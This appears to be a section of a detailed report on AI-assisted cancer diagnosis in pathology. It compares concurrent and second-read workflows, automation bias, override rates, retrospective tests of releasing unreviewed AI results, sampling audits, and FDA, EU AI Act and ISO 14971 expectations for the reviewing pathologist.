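Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, compared reading times with and without AI. Four general pathologists in Porto read 105 slides without AI, then read them again at least two weeks later with Paige Prostate's output available while they read. The median time to read and report a slide fell in the second round: from 139 to 108.5 seconds overall, from 100.5 to 82 seconds for benign slides, and from 253.5 to 206 seconds for cancer slides. All four used AI in the second round, so familiarity with the slides may explain some of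 the saving.

Suppose a pathologist reads 100 slides in a day, 60 benign and 40 with cancer, which is close to the mix in Porto. Multiplying these counts by the medians gives rough totals for unaided and concurrent reading.

Eloy and colleagues did not time second reads, so those totals depend on assumed times. In one version, the software alerts the pathologist only if it has flagged a slide that the pathologist called benign. Suppose this happens on eight slides, four false alarms and four overlooked cancers, and each takes two minutes to re-examine. In a slower version, the pathologist opens the output for every slide and spends an average of 30 seconds on it.

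| Arrangement | Time for 100 slides |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 h 30 min |
| Concurrent read | 3 h 39 min |
| Second read, alerts only | 4 h 46 min |
| Second read, every output opened | 5 h 20 min |

With alerts only, an independent first reading takes about 66 minutes a day longer than a concurrent read. For a laboratory that now reads without AI, only 16 of those minutes are extra work, and the other 50 are time it would have saved with a concurrent read.

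In the worked example of missed cancers, automation bias accounted for five misses per 1,000 cancer slides. At 40 cancer slides a day, the pathologist would see 1,000 in 25 working days and spend about 28 extra hours on second reads. If these prevented all five misses, each would take about five and a half hours to prevent. If automation bias caused only one miss per 1,000, preventing it would take the full 28 hours. Either figure is well below the 50 to 65 hours of full reading for each additional precancer in Manchester. But the time per changed diagnosis would be higher, because these figures count slides rather than patients, and many patients have cancer in several cores. Expecting an AI read may also weaken the first reading, so second reads might not prevent all the misses.

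The 50-minute saving is uncertain. In the Utrecht prostate trial, Flach and colleagues found a median of 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The breast trial recorded faster reading with AI, 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen against 6 minutes 4 seconds, but from only 27 timings, 23 of them of the same pathologist. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues add that pathologists might look more carefully if they did not have a stain to rely on. A laboratory where concurrent reads save no time gains little by giving up the independent reading.

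Stains also affect the calculation. Under the NHS protocol for second reads, pathologists had to complete all their stains before they saw the AI output, so the output could not reduce the number of stains. In the FDA-authorised workflow, a pathologist can record "defer", look at the output and then decide whether to order a stain. This keeps the first judgment independent while still allowing some stains to be avoided. A hundred slides make up about 12 cases. If the share needing a stain fell from 39 to 24 percent, as at hospital A, the pathologist would save nearly half an hour a day, though some of the omitted stains might have revealed a cancer.

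### Whether an independent reading is impractical

Browning and colleagues write that reading cases twice may not be feasible in ordinary practice and could delay reports. Hospital C completed only 11 cases in the second-read stage, which seems to support this concern. But the obstacles they name are detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication. A hospital that used second reads routinely would not need the study's forms and could limit adjudication to disagreements that might change treatment.

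The other two hospitals completed 386 second reads. Hospital B already has two pathologists report every prostate case, which presumably takes far more staff time than showing the AI output after the first diagnosis. So an independent first reading is possible, at least in a specialist centre.

In the example, even the quicker form of second read takes 30 percent more reading time than a concurrent read. A laboratory short of pathologists might have to let cases wait, which could harm other patients. A second read is still possible, but this risk is a reason to weigh the extra reading time and delays against the cancers recovered.

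A laboratory could also use second reads only part of the time. The Utrecht trials switched workflows every two weeks, so such changes are manageable. Using second reads one week in ten would add an average of about seven minutes a day in the example. This would not protect patients whose cases were read in the other nine weeks, but the laboratory could measure how often pathologists changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI output.

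### What an override rate can reveal

Hospitals may monitor their pathologists by counting how often they overrule the AI, but this rate does not show how many of the AI's errors they miss. Suppose pathologists at two laboratories overrule the AI in 2 percent of cases. In the first laboratory, the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the pathologists catch every error. In the second, it is wrong in 6 percent and they catch only a third of the errors, so 4 percent of patients get a wrong report.

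A high override rate doesn't prove that pathologists are reviewing carefully, because they also overrule correct AI output. In the laryngeal study, only about 30 percent of disagreements with the AI corrected an error it had made.

The rate also depends on what counts as a disagreement. The four pathologists in Porto recorded whether they agreed completely with the software. On cancer slides, they agreed completely between 8 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the pathologist. Some agreed so rarely mainly because they could not edit the software's measurement of tumour length and, if they rejected it, had to measure the tumour again themselves. A hospital that counted these cases as overrides might conclude that its pathologists were vigilant about diagnoses when they were correcting lengths.

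Low trust in the software did not guarantee better diagnoses. Across 420 pairs of unaided and assisted readings, the pathologists in Porto changed their answer on whether a slide showed cancer only five times. The published results for each slide show that all five changes were from a right answer without AI to a wrong one with it. The pathologist who agreed with the software least made two of the five changes. The changes involved only three slides, and Eloy and colleagues do not report the software's output for every one, so some may reflect pathologists' ordinary inconsistency rather than the software's influence. Overall accuracy was 95.0 percent without AI and 93.8 percent with it, which they describe as similar.

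Override rates would be more useful if hospitals separated flags that pathologists rejected from cancers they found without a flag, and checked a sample of both with stains or a panel of experts. Even then, the rates would cover only cases in which the pathologist and the AI disagreed. To find cancers that both missed, a hospital has to examine cases in which they agreed, as the Utrecht trials did, or plant known errors.

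### How pathologists describe using the tools

Eight of the 11 pathologists in the NHS study completed a survey at the end. They ranked the AI as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it had flagged nothing. One wrote that it was "reassuring if benign". All eight felt confident that most unflagged cases would be benign, and agreed that the software did not generally miss suspicious areas.

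They were right about most cases. But in the second-read stage, 11 of the 54 unflagged cases were diagnosed as cancer or atypical glands, including two as definite cancer. Pathologists thus valued the AI most for the kind of output that is hardest to check.

Three of the eight pathologists were concerned that the AI might influence their grades, three were not, and two were neutral. Seven said they would use the software for all their cases if it were available, and the eighth for most. Browning and colleagues describe the participants as a self-selected group with an interest in AI, so other pathologists may be less enthusiastic.

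Only one of the eight pathologists surveyed agreed that AI might reduce requests for antibody stains, although requests had fallen at all three hospitals. Pathologists may not notice how a tool changes their habits, so asking them whether they rely on it too much is a weak test for automation bias.

The Utrecht breast trial found a similar gap between what pathologists said they did and what happened. The pathologists said they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. Yet one missed the micrometastasis outlined in yellow and orange, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that this pathologist did not review the outline. Yellow outlines are numerous and rarely contain tumour, and moving between them in the viewer was slow. The researchers want the viewer to show the outlines as galleries, which might make checking them all quicker.

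Browning and colleagues also interviewed pathologists at hospital A and watched them work, which can reveal more than a questionnaire. They plan to publish those results separately. Their study ended with the concurrent reads, without a final period of unaided reading that could have shown whether the pathologists had lost any skill.

### Outcomes for patients

The NHS study and the Utrecht trials measured diagnoses, stains and time, but not whether patients lived longer or avoided unnecessary treatment. A changed report does not always change treatment. In the NHS study, the man whose lower grade allowed him to choose active surveillance had radical treatment anyway.

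Data on patient outcomes are scarce for medical AI in general. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) reports on a review by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who identified 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Three devices had trials whose main measure was patients' health, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

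The review does not show that the other devices are unsafe or useless. It may have missed some trials, because the researchers searched the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, while the NHS study and the Utrecht breast trial are registered with ISRCTN. Most of the devices are for radiology, so we can learn little about pathology from the figures. A separate 2026 review, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, concludes that the studies of prostate pathology support evaluating AI in supervised use more strongly than they support its universal clinical value.

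Outcome trials in this field would have to be large and long. If AI assistance changed the care of 1.3 percent of patients, as the NHS boards judged possible, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have about 13 whose treatment differed because of the AI. Their cancers might take ten years or more to spread.

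## Tests of releasing AI results without a pathologist's review

Researchers can test the release of unreviewed AI results without sending any to patients. They run the software on slides that pathologists have already reported, then look up the original diagnoses for the slides it labels "not suspicious". Any cancer among these slides is one that the laboratory would have missed by leaving them unread. A pathologist would still have to read the other slides.

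The original pathologists worked without the AI, so automation bias cannot have affected their reports. But the reports still contain human errors, and if the pathologist and the software both missed a cancer, the researchers will count the slide as correctly cleared.

### An early prostate test

In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021) ran Paige Prostate on 1,876 cores from 118 consecutive patients at Yale. Some of the researchers worked for Paige. Yale's pathologists had examined three stained levels of each core, cut at different depths, and ordered antibody stains when needed. The software received a scan of only one level.

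The software's result differed from the pathologists' diagnosis in 11 of the 1,382 cores it called not suspicious, or 8 per 1,000. Five of the 11 contained cancer and six contained atypical glands. This count excludes 16 cores with cancer whose scans nobody could interpret, mostly because they were out of focus. The software flagged seven of these 16 as unlike its training images, so a laboratory would presumably have sent them to a pathologist. It would have reported the other nine as benign.

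Perincheri and colleagues include these nine when they estimate the effect of releasing results without a pathologist's review. Pathologists would have read 589 cores (31 percent), and 14 of the 1,287 unread cores would have had cancer. In another 19 cores, the abnormal tissue was not on the scanned level, and the researchers counted the software's results for them as correct. A laboratory that scanned a single level would miss those as well. The last row of the table assumes the software gave no warning about any of the 19.

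| Errors counted | Cancer | Atypical | Per 1,000 cleared cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal tissue visible on a readable scan | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Also poor scans without a warning | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Also abnormal tissue on unscanned levels | 20 | 19 | 30 |

A pathologist looking at the same scans would have missed some cancers too. Two specialists, who did not know the software's answers, reviewed the disputed cores mixed with 30 others. Both missed two of the five cancers on readable scans. But blur is easy to see, so a quick check of scan quality could have recovered most of the other nine cancers. At Yale, that check could have recovered more cancers than a specialist's search of the readable scans.

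### Errors per core and per patient

A cancer missed in one core matters less if the software flags another core from the same patient, because a pathologist will then open the case. The software flagged at least one core in 84 of the 86 Yale patients with cancer.

da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, tested the same product on 100 consecutive patients in Brazil, each with samples from six regions of the prostate. The software called 379 of 579 regions benign, and two of those contained cancer, or 5 per 1,000. In both patients it flagged at least one other region, so it did not miss any of the 50 patients with cancer.

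The error rate can also look higher per patient than per core, depending on the denominator. At Yale, only 28 patients had no flagged core and would have been cleared. Two of them (7 percent) had cancer, compared with about 1 percent of the unread cores. Most of the Yale patients had cancer, so few qualified for clearance, and two misses were a large share of that group. In Brazil, the software cleared 39 patients without a miss, but with so few patients, the confidence interval includes true miss rates of up to 9 percent.

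The software also saves less work when the savings are counted by patient rather than by region. Da Silva and colleagues estimate that it would cut diagnostic time by 65.5 percent, which matches the share of regions it called benign. If a pathologist had to read every region from any patient with a flagged region, the pathologist could skip only the slides of the 39 patients with no flags.

In the same study, two pathologists working without the software agreed on a benign diagnosis for about 414 regions, 11 of which contained cancer or atypical glands. That is 27 per 1,000, five times the software's rate, although most of the 11 lesions were tiny and low-grade. The researchers used antibody stains to settle disagreements between the pathologists and the software. When the software agreed with the pathologists, the researchers took the answer as correct and stained only a random sample of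 113 slides, which revealed no errors.

The company Ibex has reported a much higher figure for cancers missed by pathologists. According to CAP TODAY's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*, the company's software found missed cancers in 13 percent of a group of consecutive patients whose biopsies pathologists had first called benign. So releasing AI results without a pathologist's review is not necessarily worse than current practice just because it would miss some cancers.

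### Newer tests

The developers of IGUANA, a program for bowel biopsies, intend it to issue reports on normal slides without a pathologist. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, examined its mistakes on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients in Coventry. IGUANA classified 220 abnormal slides as normal. Based on the published totals, it would have cleared roughly 3,000 slides without review, so about 7 percent of those reports would have been wrong.

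Most of those errors would not have hurt anyone. For 129 of the patients with a missed slide, the researchers could check how the software had classified all the biopsies from the same examination. They judged that 114 would have come to no harm, usually because another biopsy revealed the disease or because the doctor had already removed a low-risk polyp. Ten would have come to minimal harm, three to minor, one to moderate and one to major harm. Counting only these 15, at least 7 in every 1,000 patients tested would have come to some harm. When the researchers instead treated each missed slide as if it were the patient's only one, the share that would have caused harm rose from 12 to 57 percent. Missed slides would therefore be more likely to cause harm where doctors take fewer biopsies per patient.

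The same rate of misses does less harm when the software only sets the order in which pathologists read slides. Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues used AI this way on a reporting backlog in *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (2023). The AI identified 97.6 percent of cases with a tumour or a precancerous growth. The missed cases would have waited longer, but a pathologist would still have read them.

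*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* reports that in a 2026 test on prostate biopsies, the AI flagged all 109 malignant slides, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two. None of the 38 slides the AI cleared was malignant, but with so few slides, the true rate of cancer among cleared slides could still be as high as about 8 percent. The researchers had also excluded slides with serious scanning faults before the test. The AI was much less reliable at grading, matching the specialists' Grade Group in only 57 of the 109 cancers, so a laboratory could not safely release its grades without review even if it released its benign results.

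The amount of work AI could save a laboratory depends on the task. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tested AI on tissue that pathologists examine during surgery. At the chosen thresholds, the AI could rule out 68.5 percent of cases when looking for spread to lymph nodes, but only 8.8 percent when checking whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 68.8 percent of biopsies would not have needed a second pathologist's review because the AI gave a confident cancer result, but the first pathologist would still have signed every report.

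### Authorised uses

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first clearance of its kind. The certification covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads all the remaining examinations.

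No regulator appears to have authorised AI to diagnose tissue biopsies without a pathologist's review. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts seven algorithms for analysing whole-slide images that the FDA had authorised by April 2026. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) reviews four submissions and finds that every manufacturer presented its product as supporting the pathologist, not replacing them. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) mentions European products with "first-read and automated-reporting workflows", but that description could include software that drafts a report for a pathologist to check and sign. The closest precedent in pathology is FocalPoint, which allowed laboratories to file the lowest-ranked cervical slides unread.

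Some European laboratories may already skip a further test because of an AI result. Certain bowel cancers have microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair that affects treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Microsatellite Instability and KRAS, BRAF Mutations* describes a certified program, MSIntuit, that looks for signs of MSI on an ordinary slide and can remove the need for laboratory testing on up to 40 percent of slides. Its sensitivity was 95 percent, so about 1 in 20 patients with MSI could miss the laboratory test. A pathologist has already diagnosed the cancer but cannot tell by eye whether the software was right to rule out MSI. LabMedica's *AI Precision Tests Deliver Cancer Risk Insights from Routine H&E Slides* (2026) reports that MSIntuit's maker, now called Waiv, received certification under the newer European rules for an MSI test and a breast cancer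 risk score.

### AI alone and AI with a reviewer

Retrospective tests measure only the AI, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people, AI and the two together in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations, 95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved on both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to give worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

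Three of the reader studies in pathology measured pathologists alone, AI alone and the two together.

| Share of readings with this error | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate: cancer called benign | 11.3% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Prostate: benign tissue called cancer | 2.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Larynx: carcinoma missed | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Liver: wrong type of cancer | 10.2% | 15.8% | 8.6% |

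The combination did best in every row of the four except missed prostate cancers, where the AI had by far its largest advantage over the pathologists. That exception fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, but the difference between 2.6 and 3.4 percent could be due to chance.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a much larger study of breast screening in Germany, in which AI marked 56.7 percent of examinations as normal and radiologists read them anyway. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group without AI, and 15 percent fewer women would have been recalled. Vara cites this study as evidence for its certification, but Constantin points out that it tested a different way of using the software.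 The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, but they might read them differently without the easy ones.

A pathologist's review therefore helps most when the problem is easy to see, such as a false alarm or a blurred scan. It helps least when the cancer is as hard for the pathologist to see as for the AI, or when the AI's output is a risk score.

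### The case for dropping an ineffective review

A pathologist may keep signing reports but spend very little time examining the slides. In *Two-step artificial intelligence system for endoscopic gastric biopsy improves the diagnostic accuracy*, AI saved pathologists about 156 minutes, roughly 100 of them on stomach biopsies it had classified as benign. The researchers welcomed this and wrote that pathologists could pay less attention to such cases. In the German screening study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations marked normal and 30 seconds for unclassified ones. Many of those examinations were easy and needed less time, so a short reading time alone does not prove that the review was poor.

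If the pathologist finds none of the cancers that the AI misses, the patient gets the same result as with unread release, at a higher cost. The pathologist's signature also makes the arrangement look safer than it is, because the treating doctor believes that a pathologist has searched the slide and the manufacturer can present the software as a mere aid. On this argument, the laboratory should stop reviewing those slides, spend the time on doubtful ones, and require evidence that the software is safe without human review. That would mean testing it on consecutive patients, including those with bad scans, and continuing to monitor its performance. For example, Vara says its safety system sets a threshold for each site, tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, and returns the site to full reading if a signal leaves its permitted range.

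The argument for dropping the review is convincing for risk scores, because looking at the slide more carefully would not help. It is weaker for cancer detection, because pathologists in the laryngeal study recognised carcinoma in 60 percent of the readings where the AI had missed it. A laboratory that dropped the review would have missed those diagnoses. A laboratory with an ineffective review could also switch to second reads instead of dropping it.

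*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a compromise from breast imaging. The AI reports the examinations it classifies as normal with high confidence and refers the rest to radiologists without showing its predictions, apart from a warning in some cases. Radiologists therefore form an independent judgment on the examinations where it matters most. The paper objects to a similar proposal for chest X-rays, arguing that handing over only normal images wastes the AI's ability to find lesions that people miss.

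### Errors that a pathologist might still catch

Changes in equipment are one reason to keep a pathologist. Both 2021 prostate studies used the same model of scanner, and the 2026 prostate test used only one scanner, so none of them shows how the software would perform on a different one. Stains also vary between laboratories. A pathologist adjusts to a paler slide without thinking, but software may start to miss cancers with no visible sign that anything has changed.

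Other software can take over part of this work. Leica Biosystems (2026) announced in August that the FDA had cleared a program that checks scans for six kinds of fault, including air bubbles, missing tissue and poor focus. Fourteen of the 16 unreadable cancer scans at Yale were out of focus, so such a check might have caught most of them. The company's list does not include folded tissue, which spoiled another of the scans.

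Rare tumours are harder to guard against, because the software's training data may have included few or none. The bowel program missed an adenocarcinoma made up mostly of signet ring cells, in which a drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. A prostate study tested whether AI could replace antibody stains on slides that pathologists had found ambiguous. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, the AI missed three high-grade cancers with invasive growth so obvious that a pathologist would be very unlikely to overlook it. Errors like these are the best argument for having a pathologist review the results, since even a brief look might catch them.

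In the preprint of the same study, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025), the researchers lowered the threshold for suspicion to a more cautious 0.01, and the AI then missed no cancers. Laboratories would still have used 44, 42 and 21 percent fewer stains in the three groups of slides. But lowering the threshold does not help if the software gives a tumour a score close to zero.

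The software may also miss diseases it was not designed to find. The bowel program models glands, and its misses included 18 slides with granulomas (clusters of immune cells that can point to Crohn's disease or an infection) and three with spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection. The 2026 prostate program has no separate output for intraductal carcinoma. A pathologist looks for any disease on the slide, and can order deeper cuts of the tissue or read the endoscopy notes. A "normal" report issued without a pathologist's review should therefore state which diseases the software can recognise, or the treating doctor will assume it covers all of them.

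*The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis* outlines a workflow without pathologists, in which the doctor who ordered the biopsy takes responsibility for the AI diagnosis, though that doctor usually cannot read the slide. Requiring a pathologist's signature gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but it does not help find cancers unless the pathologist searches the slide. A named pathologist could instead be responsible for the decision to release results without review and for checking how often they are wrong.

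### A sampling audit

A laboratory can check by having pathologists re-read a random sample of cleared slides. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a missed cancer. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no cancer in n slides would be:

0.999ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 slides cleared by the AI contained cancer, pathologists who re-read 2,995 of them would have a 5 percent chance of finding none. So if pathologists re-read about 3,000 cleared slides and find no cancer, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the rate of cancer among cleared slides is below 1 in 1,000. For any audit that finds no cancer, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on this rate is about 3 divided by the number of slides re-read.

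Pathologists in Porto took 100.5 seconds to read a typical benign slide without AI. At that rate, the audit would take about 84 hours of reading, and more if anything went wrong.

| Result of the audit | Slides needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No misses found | about 3,000 |
| One miss found | about 4,700 |
| No misses found, by readers who overlook half of them | about 6,000 |

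The last row allows for cancers that the readers overlook as well. Readers who know that the AI has cleared a slide may search it less carefully, so the laboratory should mix in flagged slides without telling readers which are which, as the Manchester researchers did with their second readings. Antibody stains on some of the sample would reveal some of the cancers that the readers overlook.

Good software can fail this audit by chance. If the true rate of missed cancers were 1 in 2,000, half the allowed maximum, a sample of 3,000 slides would contain none only about 22 percent of the time. A much smaller sample can expose poor software. At the Yale rate of 14 cancers in 1,287 unread cores, a sample of 300 would have a 96 percent chance of containing at least one, and reading it would take little more than a day.

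These figures apply to slides, not patients. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared patients has a missed cancer, the laboratory would have to re-read the cases of about 3,000 cleared patients. At eight or nine slides per case, as in the English hospitals, that is about 25,000 slides and 700 hours of reading, so several laboratories would probably have to pool their results. After a software update, they could run the new version on the slides already re-read and would need new readings only for slides that the old version had flagged and the new one cleared.

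## What regulators and the law expect of the reviewing pathologist

The FDA relies on pathologists to catch errors made by AI software, but its rules do not require anyone to measure how many they catch. When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, it considered the risk of false results acceptable partly because the software is an adjunct, or supplement, to the pathologist's own review. Its other reason was that a qualified pathologist evaluates the case, taking the patient's history into account and ordering more tests if necessary.

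The study behind the authorisation tested only part of this protection, because the readers had neither patient histories nor stains. The averages in the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics imply that pathologists who had seen the AI output still called the slide benign in 87 of 2,736 readings of cancer slides. Pathologists who feel sure a slide is benign have little reason to order a stain, so the extra tests would not help most of these patients.

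The FDA concluded that the risk was minimal relative to the benefit, provided that pathologists used the software as labelled and fully understood how to apply its output. Pathologists are supposed to review every area of the slide before activating the output, but none of the ten operating steps in the summary includes a check that they have done so. A pathologist with a long queue could activate the output early and turn the second read into a concurrent read.

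### The FDA's rules for this class of software

The authorisation created a new class of device, which later products can join by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a procedure known as 510(k). The rules for the class appear in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*. These rules make clearance less burdensome, according to *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices*, from the College of American Pathologists (CAP).

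The label must state that the software is an adjunct, to be used with a "complete standard of care evaluation" of the slide. Taken literally, this means reading an unflagged slide as thoroughly as if there were no software. The rules do not require this reading to come first, so a concurrent read could also comply. A complete evaluation also allows little of the time saving that attracts laboratories. Paige Prostate's instructions call for a full reading before the pathologist consults the output, yet the FDA listed limited time savings among the product's expected benefits.

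The label must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. That description can alert a pathologist to a blurred scan, but not to a small cancer that the software has missed on a sharp one.

Manufacturers must test how well pathologists perform with and without the software. This test compares risk against only one baseline, the pathologist working alone. As the worked example of missed cancers shows, a product could pass even if the pathologist's review caught none of the software's misses.

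The rules call for enough cases to assess subgroups such as challenging diagnoses, but not for separate results on slides that the software gets wrong. Manufacturers could report those results with little extra work, because their reader studies already include such slides. A single study would often have only a few of them, as the Paige Prostate study did, but the FDA could combine results across products of the same type.

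### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from FDA review if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. "Independently" here means that doctors can check the reasons for a recommendation, which they can do after seeing it.

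The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance revised in January, explains what doctors need for such a review. The manufacturer should describe in plain language the inputs, the method, the data behind the method and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. The FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that this bias increases when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption.

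One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, to suggest follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers it a device, because doctors do not learn enough about its inputs, its training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

Software that analyses tissue images cannot qualify because another condition excludes image analysis, however much the manufacturer discloses. The FDA can therefore authorise a risk score that no pathologist can check, and patients depend on the FDA's review of the evidence.

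*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the FDA's January changes as incremental. Under one of them, according to Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could cover a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, for a doctor to revise and finalise.

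The FDA also treats a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software as ordinary medical information. A second program could therefore turn the first one's marks into a draft recommendation without separate FDA review. If the first program missed a cancer, the draft would still match its marks, so a doctor who compared the two would have to return to the image to find the error.

### Proposals to drop premarket review

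The FDA has been more sceptical about human review when manufacturers have proposed it as a reason to drop FDA review. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned to exempt four types of radiology software, but no pathology software, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the company claimed that radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe, either by looking at the images or through routine testing.

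The FDA rejected that claim and refused the exemption in April 2026. It pointed out that nobody may know a patient's true disease state until the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram, for example, cannot be certain whether an alarm is true without a biopsy. The FDA also reported that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers that applied had already had similar software authorised.

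Pathologists can check a false alarm more easily than radiologists can, but they are no better able to notice that an update has made the software miss more cancers. Suppose a pathologist sees 200 cancers a year and finds half of those the AI misses. If an update raised the AI's miss rate from 2 to 4 percent, the pathologist would find about four missed cancers a year instead of two, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

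An earlier attempt to lift 510(k) reviews for AI software also failed. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that the outgoing Trump administration proposed the change in January 2021, and that the Biden administration withdrew it three months later because it lacked adequate scientific support.

In its comments on the 2025 petition, the American College of Radiology proposed that a practice's accreditation depend partly on how it oversees its AI before, during and after introduction. This would make the institution responsible for finding patterns that an individual reader cannot see. A pathology laboratory could meet such a requirement with the audits and planted errors described earlier.

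In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA also proposes ranking generative AI software in medical devices by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that a risk score leaving the decision to a doctor would count as less independent than an instruction to seek emergency care. But the doctor may still have no way to check the score. The FDA partly recognises this problem when it asks whether patients are less able than professionals to judge an output, and whether use by generalists carries different risks from use by specialists. The paper is not yet draft guidance, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on it.

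### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

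Software that diagnoses cancer from tissue images is high-risk under the EU AI Act because the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices requires an outside body to assess it. Manufacturers can cover the requirements of both laws in one assessment and one technical file. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed handling AI in medical devices mainly through the device regulations, so the way Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, applies could change before then.

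Awareness is the weakest of these protections. The video warnings that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested had no clear benefit, and knowing about automation bias does not help a pathologist tell which unflagged slide contains a missed cancer. The power to override the AI is also a limited protection, since pathologists in the laryngeal study often overruled the AI when it was right.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require pathologists to judge a slide before seeing the software's output, and the Act sets no minimum reading time. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it when AI is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not extend this rule to medical diagnosis. A hospital could probably comply by training its pathologists and letting them overrule the software, even if they had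 too little time to search the unflagged tissue.

### Where the pathologist's check ranks as a safety measure

Manufacturers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. It requires them to consider three kinds of risk control in a fixed order. They should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacture, and only then rely on safety information and training for users. For instance, a machine that cannot start with its guard open is safer than one with a sticker reminding workers to close the guard. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics uses essentially the same order.

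The instruction "the pathologist must check" belongs in the last group if it appears only on the label. A manufacturer can move this protection up the order by building it into the software. The table shows one way to classify measures already discussed.

| Measure | Place in the order |
|---|---|
| The software runs only on slides the pathologist has called benign | Safe design |
| The viewer hides the output until the pathologist records a diagnosis | Protective measure |
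| A program rejects blurred scans | Protective measure |
| The label tells the pathologist to examine the whole slide | Safety information |

The first measure prevents the software from leading a pathologist to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis, even if the pathologist is inattentive. The second ensures that the pathologist records a first diagnosis, but not that they make it carefully.

A manufacturer could object that the pathologist's review is more than an instruction, because pathologists read slides whether or not a label tells them to. In ISO 14971, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and a cancer missed by the software usually harms the patient only if the pathologist misses it too. The manufacturer can therefore reasonably include the review when estimating the probability of harm, but the estimate then depends on h0, the chance that the pathologist misses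 a cancer the AI missed.

If the AI misses 20 of 1,000 cancers and the manufacturer assumes that pathologists overlook 10 percent of these, the same rate as for cancers in general, it will estimate that two patients are harmed. If pathologists actually overlook 50 percent of the cancers the AI misses, ten patients are harmed. The manufacturer would then have underestimated the risk by a factor of five, even though its figure for the AI's misses was correct.

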